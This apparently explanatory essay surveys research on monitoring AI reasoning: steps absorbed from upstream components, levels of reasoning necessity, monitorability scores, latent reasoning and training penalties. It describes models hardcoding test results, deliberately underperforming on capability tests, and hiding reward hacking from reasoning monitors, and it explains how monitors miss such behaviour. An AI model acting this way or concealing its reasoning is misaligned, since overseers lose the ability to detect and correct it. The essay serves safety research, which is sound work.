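| Real edit with the direct route closed | The answer follows the edit | The answer follows the edit | The answer is still erratic |

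The last row is there to avoid mistaking inability for absorption. A component that can't apply a checklist will fail to follow one whether or not it has another way to reach the answer. If the component is working from memory, that route can't be closed, but asking about invented names or very recent events has a similar effect. The table leaves out scores against labels because a downstream component can absorb a role whether or not the upstream component still does its job.

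A hidden code would give yet another combination. Replacing the whole intermediate output would change the answer, while editing its stated content would not.

The larger Qwen models on CRUXEval come close to the absorption column. They were fairly accurate, and editing their traces mostly did not change their answers, but the edits had much more effect when the models had to pass the traces to a program. However, Somov and colleagues tested the models only in their existing state. To show that end-task training had moved the work downstream, a researcher would have to repeat the tests on checkpoints from before, during and after that training, and find that real edits have less effect over time while the downstream component becomes more accurate on its own.

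## When monitoring intermediate steps fails

In an agent that handles expense claims, one component might find the company rule that applies to a claim. Another would receive the claim and the rule, decide whether to approve the claim, and pay it if approved. The deciding component could absorb the search for rules by learning from thousands of past decisions how claims usually turn out. It would then decide from the claim alone, while the first component kept retrieving rules that only the staff read.

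The staff might use those rules to locate errors, predict decisions, learn what influenced a decision, or intervene. Absorption harms some of these uses much more than others.

Suppose the agent wrongly approves a first-class train ticket after retrieving a rule about hotels. Fixing the retrieval won't prevent the next such error if the deciding component, like a reader that answers from memory, doesn't rely on the retrieved rule. But when the rule is right and the decision is wrong, an engineer will correctly blame the deciding component.

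A monitor can often predict the agent's decision from the rule even after the agent has absorbed the first component's role. The rule and the decision both depend on the claim, so a rule against buying alcohol will usually come before a refusal even if it has no effect on the refusal. But the predictions can be accurate overall and still miss the improper decisions. Suppose the first component finds the right rule for each of 1,000 claims, and the agent follows the rules except for 20 improper approvals. A monitor that predicts each decision from the rule will be right about 980 claims and wrong about the 20 that an auditor wants to catch.

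If an employee asks why the agent refused a claim, the retrieved rule doesn't explain the refusal, because the agent didn't use it. The agent may have refused the claim because past claims from the same office were often refused. A reward model's rationale can mislead in the same way. Of all the uses of intermediate steps, absorption most directly undermines using them to explain decisions.

Editing the rule may not help either. If the company raises its hotel limit from $150 to $200, the agent may keep refusing bills of $180. But a component that doesn't need the rule may still follow a changed one, as many readers did when a passage contradicted their memory. The staff would therefore have to test an edit before relying on it. Blocking a payment works however the agent reached its decision.

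### Steps that inform and steps that act

A component can absorb a step that only supplies information, such as finding a rule, if it already has that information. Knowledge inside the model can't move money, so a step that acts on the world, such as paying a claim, still has to happen for its effects to occur, and it leaves a trace.

Some steps both provide information and have side effects. When an agent runs a program, a capable model may be able to predict the printed result, but if the program also deletes a file, the deletion happens only if the program runs. A plan only provides information until something carries it out, so a log of actions is a better record of what an agent did than the plan it declared.

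An engineer can use this distinction to decide where to put a safeguard. Checking the retrieved rule protects the company only if the decision depends on that rule. The company is protected either way if a check on payments covers every tool that can move money and runs before the money leaves.

However, seeing an effect doesn't reveal its cause. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities gives wrong answers that are harmless in themselves. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the model's reason for giving those answers is what matters. Brodsky (2026) similarly reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

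Developers therefore read reasoning as well as actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. When a code change looks like an ordinary fix, a remark in the reasoning that it only makes the tests pass can save a reviewer a long investigation. But reasoning is an informational step, so it lacks the protection that a payment has.

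### The argument from necessity

Emmons and colleagues proposed in 2025 that written reasoning should be safe to rely on when a model needs it to reach the answer. In the best-known failures of monitoring, a hint in the question changed a model's answer but the reasoning did not mention the hint. The models could have answered those questions without reasoning, so the reasoning might have been an after-the-fact justification of an answer the network had already computed.

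If a model can't do a task without written reasoning, that reasoning can't be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. Emmons and colleagues concluded that such reasoning can give a monitor useful information. According to Bürger and colleagues, only two earlier sets of experiments, including those by Emmons and colleagues, had demonstrably used tasks that required written reasoning. Monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect in both.

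Reasoning can be necessary for an answer even if a particular influence on the answer never passes through it. The argument is right about after-the-fact explanations, but its conclusion doesn't account for this case. In a variation on the toy pipeline, suppose the right answer is $x^2 + x$, the upstream component outputs $z = x^2$, and the direct route can carry only multiples of $x$. Then $z$ is necessary because the direct route can't produce $x^2$, but the $x$ term takes the direct route. For $x = 2$ and $x = -2$, the answers are 6 and 2, but $z$ is 4 both times, so a monitor that reads only $z$ can't distinguish the two cases.

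### Levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether reasoning is necessary with four levels. A level applies to a task and the property a monitor checks for, so the same task can be at a high level for one property and a low level for another. The table uses their example of a model that diagnoses patients, where the monitor checks whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis. A *forward pass* is one run through the network, which produces one token.

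| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The case is easy enough to diagnose without written reasoning. |
| 1 | The model needs written reasoning to reach the answer. | The model has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units first. It can then take age into account in a single forward pass. |
| 2 | The property can't take effect separately from the reasoning. | Age subtly biases the reasoning that leads to the diagnosis. |
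| 3.m | The property needs at least $m$ forward passes in a row devoted mainly to it. | The model has to work through what the patient's age implies. |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Level 1 corresponds to the $x^2 + x$ pipeline. Level 2 blocks the property's direct route, but its influence can still be spread thinly over many tokens, none of which is about age.

The same scheme applies to misbehaviour. Suppose a model has to reason at length before it discovers that a programming task is too hard for it. It then cheats by writing the expected test results directly into its program, which takes no further planning. This is Level 1 because the reasoning was necessary for the output but not for the decision to cheat. Cheating that took many steps to plan would be Level 3.m.

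Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable at Level 3.m when $m$ is large enough, provided that training put no direct pressure on the reasoning, the model does not have strong control over what it writes there, and the text is legible. They think it very likely that Emmons and colleagues tested tasks at this level, which would explain the near-perfect results. This remains a hypothesis because Bürger and colleagues' own experiments reach only Level 2.

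### Scoring unmentioned influences

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's actions. One of their scores compares how often a fact must have influenced the answer with how often the reasoning reveals that influence. Bürger and colleagues build on this score.

Let $p_{11}$ be the share of runs that reach the right diagnosis when the model reasons and the record includes the patient's sex. Let $p_{01}$ be the share when the model reasons but the sentence giving the patient's sex is missing. If including the sentence helps, the fraction

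$$R = \frac{p_{11} - p_{01}}{p_{11}}$$

is the smallest share of the right answers that the patient's sex must have influenced. If it doesn't help, $R$ is zero. Let $\pi$ be the share of right answers whose reasoning actively uses the patient's sex. The monitorability score is

$$M = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

Suppose the model gets 500 of 1,000 runs right with the patient's sex in the record and 400 of 1,000 without it. Then $R = (0.5 - 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2$, so at least 100 of the 500 right answers depended on the patient's sex. If the reasoning uses it in only 10 of the 500, then $\pi = 0.02$ and $M = 0.1$, which means the reasoning shows this dependence in at most a tenth of the right answers that had it.

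$R$ is a minimum because a fact can influence an answer that the model could also have reached without it. In the example, $R$ would be 0.2 even if the model had used the patient's sex in all 500 right answers, because other evidence would have been enough for 400 of them.

A low score is therefore good evidence that influences went unmentioned. A high score means much less, because a model that listed every fact in the record as important would score 1. The score also compares only overall rates, so reasoning that named the patient's sex in 100 of the 500 answers would score 1 even if sex had influenced different answers.

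Bürger and colleagues add a test of necessity to isolate Level 1. They start the model's reply with words that introduce the final answer, so that it must answer immediately, and measure the probability of the right diagnosis. They count the reasoning as necessary only if that probability is below 1%. This excludes cases where the model already had the right answer before it began reasoning.

The test works only on certain tasks. On a yes-or-no question, guessing gives the right answer a probability of about 50%, and that probability can't fall below 1% unless the model strongly favours the wrong answer. Bürger and colleagues therefore chose hard tasks with many possible answers.

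### Diagnoses shaped by unmentioned facts

In one task, the model assigned each patient to one of ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts, including medication history and laboratory results. In another, it chose among 48 illnesses after reading an interview with a patient, and in a third, it guessed an Olympic athlete's sport from facts such as height and country. The main results are for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

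For each case and fact they scored, the researchers sampled up to 2,000 runs with the fact and 2,000 without it. They used half of the runs to choose facts with a large enough effect and the other half to compute the scores. Using the same runs for both would select facts whose effects looked large by luck, which would inflate $R$ and make the reasoning look less monitorable than it was. Guan and colleagues have released a similar correction for noisy estimates.

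A second language model labelled each fact as absent from the reasoning, merely mentioned or actively used. Models often repeat the whole record before they start to reason, so only active use counted. The labels agreed with the researchers' own in 93% to 95% of 498 checks. The researchers also read ten random samples for each observed failure and agreed in every case that the reasoning had not used the fact.

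In the thyroid task, two facts had scores close to zero even when the reasoning was necessary, and the reasoning almost never used either. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. In the task with 48 illnesses, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1. A family history of anaemia and the host city of the Games also scored below 1, but these results were not statistically significant.

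Using a patient's sex to help diagnose a thyroid condition is reasonable, since these conditions are more common in women. But a doctor who read the reasoning to find out what the diagnosis was based on would not have learned that sex was a factor.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the patient's sex affected the answer by a direct route, as in the $x^2 + x$ pipeline. They took reasoning that the model had written without this fact and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then inserted the patient's sex into the record, kept the internal state of the reasoning fixed, and made the model answer. Any change in the answer had to come directly from the inserted fact, since the reasoning could not respond to it.

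This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine field. If including the patient's sex raised accuracy by ten percentage points, only about 0.7 points would come from the direct effect at the end. Most of the influence seems to have passed through the reasoning without being mentioned there, which places these cases at Level 2.

So absorption does not explain most of this failure. The answer relied on the written reasoning, but the reasoning was a poor guide to what had influenced it. A test of reliance would have falsely reassured the engineer. Bürger and colleagues leave open how the patient's sex influenced the reasoning. It might have biased many steps slightly or affected one early choice, such as which condition to consider first.

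### The assumption behind the score

Reasoning can't record everything that happened in the network, so Bürger and colleagues require it to name only the *key* factors. But $R$ measures systematic influence, so the score rests on the assumption that any fact that systematically pushed the model towards the answer was a key factor, unless its effect was vanishingly small.

This could be false if, for example, the model gives two conditions almost equal probability based on a patient's laboratory results, and the patient's sex repeatedly decides between them. The patient's sex would then raise the success rate substantially, although nearly all of the diagnosis came from the laboratory results. To make such cases less likely, the researchers excluded effects of eight percentage points or less, and they averaged a score only when a fact had a large enough effect on more than five patients with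 the same condition. They acknowledge that these steps can't rule out the problem.

Whether the objection matters depends on what the monitor is for. A summary of the medical argument may reasonably leave out a fact that only breaks ties. But if that fact decides the outcome for one patient in five, someone checking whether the model discriminates between men and women wants to know about it.

The scores also describe many runs together, so they can't show whether the patient's sex influenced a particular run. Because sampling is random, the answer may change between two runs by chance, and removing a fact can change the generated text even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that fact. A monitor in use has to judge each run individually, which this method can't do.

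All the tasks were harmless. The experiments needed about 5,000 hours of computation on specialised chips, so the largest of the four models tested had 31 billion parameters. The results disprove the general claim that necessary reasoning is monitorable, but they provide little evidence about how often frontier models leave out the influences that matter for safety.

### Reasoning in hidden states

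Some models do their intermediate reasoning without writing it down, which is called *latent* reasoning. At each step, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. This takes fewer steps than written reasoning, but leaves no text for a person to read.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning in models with about a billion parameters. They added a hint to each question, a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The suggested answer was always correct, because a monitor could have detected reliance on a wrong suggestion from the answer alone, since the models would rarely give that wrong answer by themselves.

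Some of the models did not rely on hints at first, so the researchers trained them to. After training, one latent model solved 54.4% of school mathematics problems without a hint and 94.5% with one. The model that reasoned in writing solved 59.5% without a hint and 98.6% with one.

The most consistent monitor was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the hidden states that the model computes as it gives its answer. It worked on both mathematics and questions of everyday knowledge. On mathematics, monitors that read the written reasoning could match the probe, because the written calculation often led to one number while the model answered with another. A reader can see the absorption in these cases, since the answer didn't come from the written steps. On questions of everyday knowledge, many explanations can support the same answer, so reliance on the hint left no such mismatch.

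Ferreira and colleagues also translated the hidden states into text and trained monitors on the result. These monitors matched the probe on mathematics but not on everyday knowledge. They conclude that how well a model could be monitored depended more on the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't make written reasoning unnecessary. The probes were trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they had to detect, whereas a person reading text can notice a problem that nobody thought to label. The probes also did less well on a new set of everyday-knowledge questions, and the latent models took only a few steps on problems that were easy by current standards.

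A separate approach measures how much a model could compute between one readable step and the next. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* counts the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through text. For a standard language model, this depth is roughly

$$\text{layers} \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 h \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $h$ is the size of a hidden state and $n$ is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, $h = 8{,}192$ and $n = 131{,}072$, the depth is $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Writing more reasoning barely changes this figure, because each written token ends the chain. But 100 latent steps in a row would raise it to 516,000. A *looped* model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it writes a token, multiplies the depth by the number of loops.

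No openly available model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. The measure depends only on the design, so a developer can compute it before training. It gives an upper limit on what the direct route could compute, but does not measure what a trained model actually computes there. It also counts written reasoning as readable even if training has made it hard to understand.

### What models can do without writing

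A model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning is more direct evidence. As that ability grows, the necessity argument applies to fewer tasks. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 0.5% of the time when it has to answer immediately, and its successor does so 30% of the time. The task then moves from Level 1 to Level 0, even if the successor's written reasoning looks the same as the first model's.

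OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models' ability to work without written reasoning improves as base models (models before fine-tuning) get better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also improve it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Developers can't easily avoid this cause, because better text prediction is a basic aim of training a language model. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how perplexity relates to the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that their models can complete without written reasoning.

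OpenAI also measured how well models can control their written reasoning when instructed to. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

The most discussed case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Redwood Research, its reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe it does less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin also notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to report such changes. Press reports describe Astra as a looped model. Redwood Research considers the evidence consistent with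 a deeper architecture but says the cause is unclear.

The UK's AI Security Institute has seen the same trend in tests it ran on frontier models before their release. Drawing on those tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

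Greater ability leaves more room for absorption, but a model that can skip its reasoning may still write it out and use it. Training also affects whether it does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, which requires no labels or monitor. The reward improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and in other models it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. It seems best suited to predicting what a model will do. Reasoning that states a diagnosis is highly informative about the output, but it can still leave out the patient's sex, even if that influenced the diagnosis.

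### A penalty on the reasoning

A model can also stop mentioning something in its reasoning because training discouraged it from doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) to the model's written reasoning.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

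Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the behaviour had got worse.

Absorption could have produced the same change in the reasoning, but a comparison suggests the penalty caused it. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. If the model had stopped needing to write about shortcuts as it improved, those mentions should have declined there too. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger runs.

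In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI added a monitor of the agents' reasoning to the training reward. A small amount of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, they kept exploiting flaws in their tests, but their reasoning no longer revealed it.

The two causes call for different remedies. In absorption, training neither rewards nor penalises the reasoning itself, and the model omits steps it can do without writing them down. A penalty instead lowers the reward when certain words appear in the reasoning, though the model may still depend on its reasoning for everything else. Google now avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. This removes the pressure to leave shortcuts unmentioned, but it does nothing to make a model write down work it can do without writing.
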